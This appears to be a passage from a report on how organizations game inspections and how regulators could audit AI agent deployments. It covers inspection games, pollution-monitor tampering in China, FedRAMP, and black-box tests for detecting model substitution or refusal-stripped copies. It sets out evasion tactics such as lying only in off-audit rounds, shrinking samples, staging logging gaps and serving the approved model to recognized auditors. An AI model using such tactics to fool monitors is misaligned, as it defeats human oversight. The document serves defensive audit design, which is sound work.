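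Avenhaus illustrates the idea with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. A passenger who cares only about money is indifferent between paying and dodging when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, that is one trip in 20. Munich's real figures were close to this ratio, and in the model fines then just cover the cost of the inspectors. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of it. One reason, Avenhaus suggests, is that regular fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they could check anyone, and that these few seconds of warning were enough to spoil some of the checks.

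These games also produce a "paradox of penalties". *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which models an AI system and its auditor as players, finds that a larger penalty makes the auditor check less often. The violation rate stays the same because it depends only on the auditor's costs and rewards. An auditor who expects good behavior has little reason to check, and the auditee knows this.

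The solution is for the inspector to announce a random schedule and commit to it, for example by using a roulette wheel to decide each period whether to inspect. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. If the inspector can commit, the inspected party obeys the rules until it has counted the last inspection, then violates them freely.

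The best schedule takes this counting into account. With one inspection in 12 months and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, the inspector should give each month from January to November a 1 in 13 chance of a visit, and December a 2 in 13 chance. An early visit leaves the rest of the year unguarded, so regulators with a fixed annual budget could keep a few checks in reserve or refuse to say how many they have. The model assumes that an inspector always catches a violation committed in the same period as the visit, which is not true if a company can switch to compliance while the inspector is at the door.

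### Fixed dates or random ones?

A regulator that can make only a few checks may deter more companies by concentrating them on part of an industry than by spreading them randomly across all of it. Suppose it can check 10 percent of companies, but a company will obey only if it faces at least a 20 percent chance of a check. If the regulator spreads its checks evenly, it deters nobody. If it announces that it will check only one half of the industry, companies in that half face a 20 percent chance and obey.

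Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, applies this reasoning to schools. Announcing exactly what the test will cover can be better for students who find learning hard, because they may not study at all if they could be tested on anything. Lazear concludes more broadly that monitoring should be predictable when it is very expensive and random otherwise. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, use a similar theory to explain why police sometimes alternate between light enforcement and short bursts of heavy enforcement, and find support for it in Belgian speeding data.

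A student who crams for an announced test probably remembers some of the material afterward, but a company that switches to its approved configuration for an announced audit can switch back the same afternoon. Lazear's case for predictability is therefore much weaker for live configurations, though it may hold for preparation that has lasting benefits, such as training engineers or writing an incident plan.

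In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) distinguish two purposes of inspection, giving the company a reason to maintain quality and informing the regulator about that quality. For the first purpose, the best policy is random inspection, with the same chance of an inspection at every moment. If there were predictable gaps, the company would engage in "window dressing", raising its effort before an inspection and lowering it afterward. For the second purpose, it is best to inspect at fixed intervals, because the regulator learns little from an inspection soon after the last one.

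When both purposes matter, the best policy in the model gives a company that has just been inspected a "holiday" of fixed length. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some companies and moves the rest into a pool that faces random inspections. The model assumes that companies care about their reputations more than fines and that quality tends to last. The second assumption fails for a configuration that can change in seconds. An inspection result goes out of date almost at once, so a company could cheat throughout a holiday from checks of the live system.

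Ball (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, finds that periodic inspections are best if effort mainly brings breakthroughs sooner, and random ones are best if it mainly delays breakdowns. Safeguards on AI agents exist to prevent breakdowns, so this result also favors random checks for an AI workforce.

By contrast, *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that predictable inspections achieve the greatest possible compliance in a model where companies can report their own breaches. The regulator inspects on a regular cycle, which it suspends while a company admits to being in breach. But a company in this model cannot end a breach at will. It can only work to fix it and wait, so an approaching inspection pressures it to confess. A company that can restore compliance in ten seconds does not have this reason to report a breach.

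### When more audits bring more hiding

A company that expects more audits can improve its behavior or get better at hiding. Plambeck and Taylor (2016), in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, study this choice for factories that supply well-known brands. They identify a "backfiring condition" under which more auditing leads a supplier to put more effort into hiding and less into preventing harm. Publicizing bad audit results or penalizing suppliers for trying to deceive the auditor can have the same effect.

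A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a buyer has a 40 percent chance of auditing a factory, and the factory manages to hide faults from half of its audits. The buyer then has a 20 percent chance of finding a dangerous fault. If the buyer doubles the audit rate to 80 percent and the factory responds by hiring forgers who succeed 80 percent of the time, that chance falls to 16 percent, and the factory has less reason to fix the fault.

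Plambeck and Taylor find that auditing is likely to backfire when a supplier will probably succeed in hiding the truth. They also find that paying such a supplier less makes it take more care, contrary to the usual view that lower pay leads suppliers to cut corners. This is a theoretical result, and their evidence that such suppliers are common is anecdotal. Newswise reports that Taylor's examples include hidden wastewater pipes and software that produces two sets of reports.

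An AI company that can pass any check by switching to its approved configuration in ten seconds seems to meet the condition. If a regulator moved from one announced check a year to one a month, the company would have a reason to automate the switch and test it regularly, but no new reason to use the approved configuration between checks. The regulator would do better to first shorten the notice or get evidence from outside the company, and then add checks.

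### A simulated company that games its audits

Most of these models allow only one kind of cheating. Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated several kinds in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*. In each of 12 rounds, a company reports a percentage from 0 to 100, such as a measure of how well it moderates content. The rounds represent six years of the twice-yearly reports that the European Union requires of very large online platforms. In an audited round, the auditor learns the true figure and flags the report if the gap between the two figures is too large to be sampling noise. They ran each combination of reporting strategy and audit policy 30 times.

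They tried five dishonest strategies. The table shows how each fared against an auditor who examined every third round on dates the company knew.

| Strategy | What the company reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The true figure plus 5 points | Caught at the first audit |
| Cherry-pick | The highest of five noisy estimates | Usually caught at the first audit |
| Delay | The figure from two rounds earlier | Caught late or not at all in many runs |
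| Attrition | The true figure plus 5 points, from a much smaller sample, when the true figure is low | Never caught |
| Off-audit drift | The true figure in audited rounds, and 5 points more in the others | Never caught |

The other four audit policies were a single audit, four audits on random but published dates, regular audits that also rejected any report based on fewer than 500 people, and two scheduled audits followed by constant auditing if the auditor saw a suspicious gap. None of the five policies ever caught off-audit drift. Random dates didn't help because the company knew them, and the last policy never triggered constant auditing because the company was honest whenever the auditor looked.

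Burnat and Davidson then kept the four random audit dates secret and tried two strategies that a company could use without knowing them. The company could add 5 points in every round, or guess four audit dates and be honest only on those. The auditor caught both strategies in all 30 runs, after an average of 1.3 rounds for the first and 2.1 for the second.

This perfect record is less surprising than it looks. There are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12, and the guessing company escapes only if it picks the exact four that are audited. Both strategies also involve lying in at least eight rounds, whereas a company that lied in just one would have a two in three chance of escaping four secret audits. As the formula at the start of this section predicts, secret audits are very likely to catch a company that cheats frequently but will often miss one that cheats occasionally.

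**Attrition** instead succeeds by shrinking the sample, which widens the margin of error. If a report covers 1,000 people and the figure is near 50 percent, the auditor treats any gap of up to about 3.1 points as noise. If it covers 100 people, the margin grows to 9.8 points, so the auditor would dismiss a 5-point lie as noise. Burnat and Davidson prove that a company that can shrink the sample can hide a lie of this size even from an auditor who examines every round. An AI company could do the same by handing over 100 conversation logs instead of 1,000.

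The policy with a minimum of 500 people caught attrition at its first audit. It would also reject an honest report from a company with only 300 users, so a regulator using such a minimum needs an exception for small populations and a way to stop large companies from claiming it.

The auditor also sometimes flagged honest companies. When Burnat and Davidson added ordinary sampling noise to truthful reports, four audits produced at least one false alarm in 17 to 20 percent of runs. A stricter threshold cut this to 6.5 percent or less, but the auditor then took an average of 4.2 rounds to catch cherry-picking instead of 2.7.

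All the data in the simulation are synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson chose some of the settings, including the 5-point lie and the tenfold cut in sample size, so that the strategies would have an effect. The simulation has no payoffs, and its companies don't learn from being caught, so it cannot show which strategy a company would prefer or whether a fine would deter it. The results show which audit designs have loopholes, but not how many real companies exploit them. The simulation also leaves out changes of model version, so its companies lie about a system but never swap it for another.

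## Does continuous monitoring stop organizations from gaming inspections?

In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, no audit policy caught a company that told the truth only in the rounds it knew the auditor would examine. Continuous assurance removes this opportunity by examining every round. It needs a sensor or log that records what happens, a rule that defines a problem, an alert when a record breaks the rule, and someone who has to respond. In China's air pollution network, for example, stations send readings to the central government in real time, the system raises an alert if neighboring stations disagree, and officials can then investigate.

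### China's automatic monitors

Before the automatic monitoring network went live, city environmental bureaus collected the pollution readings and submitted them to the central government, which did not validate them. Local leaders' promotions depended partly on meeting pollution targets, and a bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. The central government then told 190 cities to connect their stations to the network by January 2013 or January 2014.

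*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometers wide, immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic meter, about 35 percent of the average level afterward. The stations measured PM10 with the same equipment as before, and satellite readings did not jump, so the rise showed that the stations had been under-reporting, not that the air had suddenly become worse.

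In a separate analysis of 74 cities, Greenstone and colleagues found clear under-reporting in 33. The under-reporting tended to be larger in poorer cities and those with dirtier air. The new system also required 20 hours of readings for a daily average instead of 12, which made it harder to leave out hours of high pollution. The higher readings lasted, so the cities had not found an equally effective way to cheat.

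### Cotton in the samplers

Cities still maintained their own stations after automation, and they found smaller ways to manipulate the readings. A common trick was to spray water near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes removed it when the readings fell implausibly low. The data still reached Beijing in real time, but the sensors were measuring cleaner air than people were breathing.

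In 2016 the central government handed nearly all the stations to six private firms, which it selected and paid itself. It gave each firm cities in several provinces, partly to keep the firms from forming close ties with local officials. The same six firms also sell monitoring equipment and services to city governments. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that once a firm had taken over a city's stations, its chance of winning a contract from that city in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms. The base rate was 12.5 percent.

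After a city signed such a contract, the pollution reported by its stations fell by 3.3 to 5 percent, depending on the measure, but satellite readings around the stations showed no significant change. The city also became less likely to penalize polluters within 15 kilometers of a station, compared with those farther away. The reform led to extra contracts only in cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger and so could still hope for promotion.

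This evidence is indirect, because Fisman and colleagues infer tampering from the gap between the ground and satellite readings. The cities also chose when to sign contracts. But the two sets of readings moved together until the first contract and diverged immediately afterward, which would be unlikely if the firms were reporting honestly.

### Chimneys and satellites

Chinese power plants had more control over their monitors than the cities had over theirs, because the sensors were in the plants' own chimneys. From the end of 2013, coal plants and other large polluters had to upload hourly readings to public websites. In July 2014 the legal limit for sulfur dioxide from existing coal plants fell from 400 milligrams per cubic meter to 200 in most of the country, and to 50 in populous, heavily polluted "key regions".

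*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the chimney readings with satellite measurements. A satellite can't easily separate one plant's smoke from its neighbor's, so the study used 35 plants that each dominated the power capacity within 35 kilometers. In regions with the looser limit, the plants reported a 32.5 percent fall in SO2 after the deadline, and the satellite measurements showed a 20.8 percent fall. In the key regions, which had the tighter limit, the plants reported a 51 percent fall, but the satellite measurements showed almost none.

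One explanation is that plants facing the strictest limit falsified readings or left out the bad ones. They had an incentive to do so, because the penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit. Some plants had gaps in their data, averaging 19 days, when they reported that their pollution controls were not working properly. In key regions, reported compliance was much better after such a gap than before it, but elsewhere it barely changed. Another possibility is that plants shifted work to dirtier boilers that had no monitors, in which case every published reading could have been accurate.

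The key-region result rests on only about a fifth of the monthly observations, so the 51 percent figure is imprecise. Many plants also reported their own violations. In key regions, the share of hours within the limit fell from 100 percent to about 50 percent when the new standard took effect, a drop that plants would be unlikely to report if they were making up all their numbers. Karplus and colleagues conclude that manipulation was far from universal but may have increased where compliance was harder or more expensive.

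### Monitors that go offline

An operator can skip a reading instead of falsifying it. American states run the monitors used to determine whether their counties meet federal air standards, and each monitor is typically allowed to miss up to 25 percent of its required readings each quarter. Regulators ignore the missing days. Zou showed that polluters adapt to monitors that run one day in six. Zou and two colleagues later studied monitors that are supposed to run every day.

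Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined an air pollution monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse. It stopped recording for 13 days in September 2013, just as officials deliberately caused a huge traffic jam at the nearby George Washington Bridge. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. To test whether the monitor tended to stop recording when pollution was high, the researchers looked at 21 high-pollution alerts that the city issued between 2007 and 2014. Local agencies issue these alerts based on forecasts, and in many states the same agencies run the monitors. The Jersey City monitor normally recorded data on 88 percent of days, but that rate was about a third lower on alert days.

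They then tested 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. For each monitor, they moved the alerts to random dates thousands of times and checked how often chance alone produced a change as large as the real one. If alerts had no effect on any monitor, the test would flag about 5 percent of them by chance. It flagged nearly 12 percent, and the excess consisted of monitors that recorded less around alerts. Most of the suspicious monitors were in 14 metropolitan areas, including 23 of the 86 tested in the Phoenix area. Suspicious monitors were also more common in counties that were violating federal standards.

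EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. Even if the reason was that innocent, the monitors missed the episode. Weather doesn't seem to explain the outages, since models given detailed weather data could not predict when a monitor would miss a day. Most monitors showed no sign of the pattern, and where it did appear, it can't prove what any particular technician intended.

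The EPA uses a much harsher rule for missing data in its Acid Rain Program, which requires power plants to hold allowances for the sulfur dioxide they emit. If a plant records fewer than 90 percent of hours, the EPA fills the gaps with the highest reading from the previous 720 recorded hours. A plant therefore gains nothing by going offline on a bad day, and compliance with monitoring has been nearly perfect. For city air, Mu and colleagues propose the gentler remedy of estimating missing values from monitors within 20 miles. Those estimates track real readings well but could fill only 39 percent of the gaps, because many monitors have no other monitor that close.

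### From annual audits to frequent checks

Business computing has moved toward continuous assurance more slowly. Technology companies often show their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines their controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. The report covers either one date (Type I) or a period (Type II). Tidying up for a single day is less likely to work with a Type II, but the auditor usually tests only a sample of records, after the fact. Suppose a company made 500 configuration changes in a year and two of them lacked approval. An auditor who checked 25 at random would have about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one of the two. A program that checked every change as it happened would catch both, if the approval records were accurate.

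The US government is trying to move from periodic audits to continuous monitoring in FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. Under its older process, Rev5, a provider describes its security in a document that often exceeds 800 pages, and an outside assessor examines it once a year. FedRAMP announced a replacement, 20x, in March 2025 and ran pilots until March 2026. Under 20x, a provider uses automated checks to show that its security measures are working. FedRAMP argues that engineers now change systems too quickly for providers to wait for a future audit.

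The required monitoring is periodic, not strictly continuous. A standard from the pilots, FedRAMP's *persistent validation and assessment*, requires providers to run the automated checks at least once every seven days, or every three days at the stricter level. At least every three months, they must also check anything a machine can't test. This schedule can catch an expired certificate or an open port much sooner than a yearly check. But the provider runs the checks itself and knows when they run, so a company that could swap configurations in ten seconds could easily be compliant for each one. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* keeps outside assessments in the rules that took effect in July 2026, so the automated checks supplement the auditor.

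The program is still small. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that the AI company Perplexity had just become the first to earn a full certification at Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level. Seven products had the entry-level Class A. Others, including ChatGPT, held certifications from the pilot phase, and nearly 100 products had begun the process. Nobody had a full certification at Class B or at Class D, the highest level. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* states that FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027. It is too early to know whether providers under 20x game their checks less than they gamed annual audits, and there is no independent measure of their security comparable to satellite data on air pollution.

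FedRAMP has also had to abandon the term "continuous monitoring" for most purposes. Rev5 already required continuous monitoring, but FedRAMP found that most people involved had come to understand it as vulnerability scans, which are automated searches for known weaknesses in software. The new term, "ongoing certification", covers much more. Nobody needed to cheat for the broad requirement to be narrowed to the part that was easiest to automate, and providers could then meet it without monitoring the rest.

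### Where the gaming goes

Continuous monitoring removes the advantage of knowing the inspection date, but organizations can still game it. They can tamper with the instrument, as with the cotton in Xi'an; exploit outages, as with the American monitors; define monitoring loosely, as when it came to mean scanning; or take advantage of equipment that isn't monitored, such as boilers without sensors.

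If the company with 10,000 agents had to keep a live log of each agent's configuration, it could use all of these tactics. It could falsify the log, persuade the regulator that the log need only cover model weights, or give the forbidden work to a contractor's agents. It could also stage a logging failure whenever it wanted to run a different configuration. If the regulator allowed gaps as large as those allowed for air monitors, the company could run its agents unlogged for about 91 days a year.

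Continuous monitoring in China appears to have reduced cheating overall, rather than only moving it elsewhere. Automation exposed under-reporting equal to about 35 percent of measured pollution, while later collusion with monitoring firms amounted to 3 to 5 percent. These figures come from two studies that cover different years and use different methods, but the gap between them is large. Karplus and colleagues also found that chimney and satellite readings fell by almost the same amount, about 27 percent, at the most isolated plants in regions with the looser limit, where plants could meet the new limit and apparently did.

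All this evidence comes from a field where researchers had an independent measurement. Without satellites, the Chinese stations' readings after 2016 would have looked like steady progress. An auditor of an AI workforce needs a similar check, such as the model provider's bills, records held by banks and customers, or remote attestation from the hardware. The auditor should also treat gaps in the logs the way the Acid Rain Program treats missing data. If the rules counted every unlogged hour as an hour in a forbidden configuration, the company would have good reason to keep its logs running, and an honest company would pay for a backup logging system.

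### Cost, unread alerts and captured auditors

Continuous monitoring can be expensive. China expected its network to cost more than 2 billion yuan, mostly for instruments to measure pollutants that its stations had not covered before. Monitoring software requires fewer new sensors because computer systems already keep logs, so much of the expense is storing the records and paying people to investigate. A regulator could limit continuous checks to the 300 agents that move money and sample the rest.

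Those investigators may have far too many alerts to read. If the regulator's system checks 10,000 agents every hour, it makes 240,000 checks a day, and a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 produces 240 false alerts. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 40 hours every day. Grouping alerts with the same cause would help, since one faulty update can set off thousands. It would also help to plant test alerts to see whether anyone answers. FedRAMP similarly tests providers' security inboxes every quarter and publishes the results.

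An alert may achieve little even when people read it. The Chinese power plants published hourly readings that showed them breaking the new limit, yet in June 2016, two years after the deadline, nearly half the plants in key regions still did not comply. Some needed new equipment to do so. The rules for an AI workforce could state in advance what happens after an alert, such as suspending the agent's access to payments until someone explains the change.

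Companies also object that a live feed would expose trade secrets, customers' data and the actions of individual employees. The regulator often needs less than the full record. A company could file a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file is altered, and the auditor could compare it with the hashes of approved configurations without seeing the contents. This suits model weights better than system prompts, because even correcting a typing error in a prompt changes its hash. A matching hash also doesn't prove that the agents are running the file the company hashed. Engineers who approve changes could appear under pseudonyms unless an investigation needs their names. But staff who know that a regulator may read their notes will probably write less candidly, so the regulator will learn less from them.

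The objection about independence is harder to answer. An auditor who helps design a monitoring system has a reason to defend it, much as Andersen approved structures at Enron that it had advised on. Resident inspectors face a similar risk of growing too close to the people they watch. China's central government anticipated the problem and paid the monitoring firms itself, but cities could still win them over with other contracts. Banning monitors from doing other business with the organizations they monitor could prevent this, but Fisman and colleagues suspect that a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding. That is a serious drawback where few firms have the necessary skills. In that case, a regulator could let one firm build the system and hire another to try to fool it, paying the second firm for each fault it finds.

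## Can an outsider tell from its answers which model is running?

Satellites gave researchers a measurement of China's air that the cities could not tamper with. The closest equivalent for an AI workforce may be the agents' answers, which customers, suppliers and regulators can collect without relying on the company's logs. Black-box tests use these answers to infer which model wrote them. They are good at catching a provider that has switched to an entirely different model without trying to hide it. They are much weaker at detecting small changes, and weaker still when the company recognizes the auditor.

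### One test, step by step

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it can answer the same question in many ways. An auditor with a copy of the model a service claims to run can run it repeatedly to learn which answers are typical, then test whether the service's answers fit that pattern.

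Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a standard statistical problem, deciding whether two samples come from the same source. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a version that needs only one answer from the service per question:

1. The auditor sends the service an ordinary-looking request and keeps the answer.
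2. The auditor runs the same request on their own copy of the model, say 100 times.
3. The auditor scores all 101 answers by how unexpected their tokens are. At each point in an answer, the copy ranks every possible next token from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear.
4. The auditor finds the position of the service's answer among the other 100. If 30 of them have lower scores, its position is 0.30.
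5. The auditor repeats this with many other requests.

If the service runs the named model, its answer is just one more draw from the same source and is equally likely to land anywhere, so the positions spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a different model wrote the answers, they will often look unexpected to the auditor's copy and bunch up near 1. To measure the unevenness, the auditor sorts the n positions from the smallest, r(1), to the largest, r(n), and computes

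ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²

where the sum runs over i from 1 to n. Four evenly spaced positions (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give about 0.02, while 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give about 0.61. An honest service would produce a figure that high less than 5 percent of the time, which is the threshold Zhu and colleagues use for concluding that the models differ. A real audit would use far more than four requests.

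### Where the methods fail

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several detection methods against a provider that wants to save money without getting caught. Such a provider could quantize the model, which means storing its weights with less precision so that it needs less memory.

Classifiers trained on models' writing styles could not detect quantization. In earlier research, such classifiers had identified which of several models wrote a text about 98 percent of the time. When Cai and colleagues used them to distinguish a model from its quantized copy, they were right about half the time, no better than chance. Exam scores did not help much either, since a large Llama model scored 78.2 percent on a general-knowledge test and its quantized copy scored 77.8. A provider could also recognize published exam questions and send only those to the real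 model.

Asking the model what it is works even less well. The models usually gave the right family and developer but could rarely state their own size or precision. Other companies' models often gave the wrong name when the system prompt told them to claim to be Llama.

The test from Gao and colleagues did better on larger models when every answer came from the quantized copy. When only a fifth of the answers came from it, the test flagged the provider about 5 percent of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an honest provider.

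The strongest evidence came from log probabilities, which some providers return to show the probability the model assigned to each token. Even a small change to the model's weights visibly alters them. But the provider decides whether to return them, and in March 2025 several, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service, did not. The auditor also needs a copy of the model for comparison, which rules out most proprietary models unless the developer helps.

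### Honest services differ too

Two honest providers running the same weights can give different answers. Cai and colleagues turned off the random choice of tokens and sent 100 requests to commercial services and to their own copies of the models. The outputs never matched exactly. Different chips and software round numbers slightly differently, and once a single token changes, the rest of the answer can change too. Providers also choose the temperature (how much randomness to allow), any repetition penalty, and the system prompt.

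These choices make a failed test hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Some were further from the real model than a completely different model would have been. The differences are evidence that something had changed, but the cause could have been quantization, a software error or an unusual setting.

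Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, treat a provider as honest if its settings fall within a legitimate range, instead of requiring a single correct setting. They also address providers that substitute a cheaper model for only some requests, a practice that *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. Their test relies on the fact that a legitimate change of setting, such as a higher temperature, shifts all the answers together, making them slightly more or less surprising, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out.

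The auditor first scores how unlikely each answer is under a copy of the named model, compared with that model's typical output. The auditor then finds the temperature at which these scores center on zero, which removes most of the effect of legitimate settings, and counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations too high. To set a limit on this count, the auditor runs the named model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings and finds, for each setting, the count that honest batches exceed at most 5 percent of the time. The limit is the highest of these counts, which in the main tests was between five and eight answers out of 200.

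Mei and colleagues required a false alarm rate of no more than 10 percent at every honest service. The highest rate across 26 services was 6.9 percent. When a provider diverted a tenth of 200 requests to a substitute, the test caught it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. Mei and colleagues also adapted rival tests from Gao and Zhu to the same broad definition of honesty. The adapted tests caught none of the main substitutions at this rate, but an independent comparison would be more convincing.

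Their own test had trouble detecting when a provider substituted the previous release of the same model. In one set of long answers, it caught the substitution at most 7 percent of the time, even when the provider used the older release for a quarter of requests and the auditor sent 400 requests. This matters to a regulator because the previous release may be the one with a known safety flaw.

The false alarm rate also depends on which settings the auditor lists as honest. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties off the list, the model developer's own service failed 27 percent of audits in one set of short answers. A service that openly added its own system prompt failed 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. These failures are false alarms for a customer who only wants the right model, but they would be useful to a regulator who had approved a particular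 system prompt.

### A signature in the summary

Some AI services hide a model's full reasoning but show users a short summary of it. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put a signature in this summary without changing the answer. Before the service launches, the auditor assigns each model a secret list of tokens and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them slightly more often in its summaries. Later, the auditor counts the listed tokens in a summary and checks whether the count is typical of the model the service claims to be running.

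The provider has to run the add-on, so the test would suit a regulator who can require that. But if the service produces answers and summaries separately, a cheap model could write the answer while the named model writes the summary. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their test verifies only the summary in that case. They also define a model's identity by its family and size, so a copy altered to no longer refuse requests would count as the same model.

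### How often resellers serve something else

Resellers offer access to AI companies' models, often at a discount or in countries where the developers do not sell. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular resellers with a fingerprinting tool, which sends a fixed set of questions and looks for the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers most resembled those of a different model from the one named. In three more, the named model was the best match, but the answers were unusually different from that model's. Two of the resellers sold a model as GPT-5 whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

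When the researchers tested the fingerprinting tool on models they controlled, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases, so false alarms probably account for only about one of the 24 results. However, four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the one named. A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to choose such a model, so careless routing or tool errors may explain some of the mismatches.

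A matching fingerprint does not guarantee the same performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, yet it scored about 37 percent on a medical exam there, compared with 84 percent through Google's own service. One method of tricking the model into giving harmful answers scored 0.90 on a harmfulness scale through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a researcher who tested only a resold version would have underestimated the risk of the official one.

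In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten gateways, which sell access to several companies' models through one account. Their classifier attributed 97 percent of answers from OpenAI's own service to GPT-5. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13 to 97 percent, with five at 89 percent or higher and four at 71 percent or lower. The intermediate figures could come from a mixture of models or from settings that confuse the classifier. One gateway scored 92 percent for GPT-5 but charged 63 percent more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied.

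Neither study estimates how common substitution is across the industry. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues decline to generalize to the other 14 resellers they found. A company that rents agents directly from the developer faces a different risk. Still, the results show that a company buying through a reseller should check the reseller's claim before repeating it to a regulator.

### A copy without refusals

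The company with 10,000 agents has more reason to alter its approved model than to replace it, because a copy that never refuses would still do the ordinary work well. It would also answer ordinary requests almost as before. Suppose the altered copy gives a noticeably different answer to one ordinary request in 1,000. An auditor who sends 200 such requests has about an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one of those answers. Asking for help with a forged safety record would reveal the difference much faster, but it would look like a test, so the company could send that request to the original model.

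Fine-tuning usually leaves some trace in unrelated answers. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 samples, and their test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the data, even when they trained the model on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia passages. Whole-model swaps were easier to detect. The test caught every swap between models of different families, even in a harder version that compared the text character by character. Where log probabilities are available, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning.

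But finding a change does not show whether it removed the refusals, and honest providers fine-tune their models too. An auditor looking for a fine-tune also needs a test that detects fine-tuning, and Zhu and colleagues point out that researchers design fingerprints to survive it, so that a developer can recognize its own model in someone else's product.

Detecting changes to a model is hard even with inside access. Egler (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI auditor the training data and the models from before and after fine-tuning. The auditor caught 56.2 percent of the harmful fine-tunes at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, looks for signs of missing safeguards in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Different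 ways of removing refusals leave different traces in the activations, and the method detects only some of them. An outsider who sees only the model's answers could not use either approach.

### When the company knows who is asking

A company that recognizes the auditor can answer with the approved model and pass every test described so far, much as Uber showed inspectors a false app. It may not need a second model, since it could change a few answers instead. Godinot and colleagues consider an auditor who checks whether a model, such as one that screens loan applications, approves two groups at similar rates. The auditor sends 200 applications from each group. Changing one answer moves that group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so a company whose gap is one point over the limit can pass by changing two answers.

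To catch this, the auditor can include some questions to which it already knows the company's real answers, perhaps because it asked them earlier from an ordinary customer's account. Suppose the company changes m of n answers, the auditor has k known answers, and q is the probability that the company fails to recognize one of these questions as a trap. The chance of catching the company is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

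If two of 400 answers have changed and q = 0.8, an auditor who knows five of the original answers has a 2 percent chance of detecting the change, and one who knows 50 has only an 18 percent chance.

Godinot and colleagues improve these odds by hiding from the company which answers the auditor sees. The auditor and the company first agree on a larger set of questions, say 2,000. The company answers all of them and files a cryptographic digest of its answers so that it cannot change them later. The auditor then retrieves 400 of the answers without the company learning which ones.

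This last step uses private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted list of 0s with a single 1 marking the wanted entry. The company cannot read the list but combines it with its whole database of answers and sends back an encrypted result that only the auditor can open. One retrieval from a database of about a gigabyte takes roughly a tenth of a second.

The company now has to change answers throughout the larger set, not just the ones that matter, and to change more than the minimum in case the auditor's random 400 show a wider gap. In simulations with 50 known answers, the chance of catching a company that wanted to hide half its disparity rose from 20 to 36 percent for gender in credit data, and from 68 to 90 percent for race in data on criminal reoffending. The chance rose because the simulated company, to be safe, erased the whole gap instead of half of it. A company willing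 to risk failing the audit would change fewer answers and be harder to catch.

For an AI workforce, the protocol would stop a company from adjusting selected answers, but the company could still run all 2,000 questions through its approved configuration. The auditor would then have to use the known answers to catch it. If the approved and forbidden configurations reach different decisions on 5 percent of payment requests, 50 known answers would give the auditor about an 87 percent chance of catching the company, again with q = 0.8. The auditor could get these answers from suppliers whose invoices the agents had already accepted or rejected. This works better for yes-or-no decisions than for written answers, which vary even when the company is honest.

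### What the auditor must keep private

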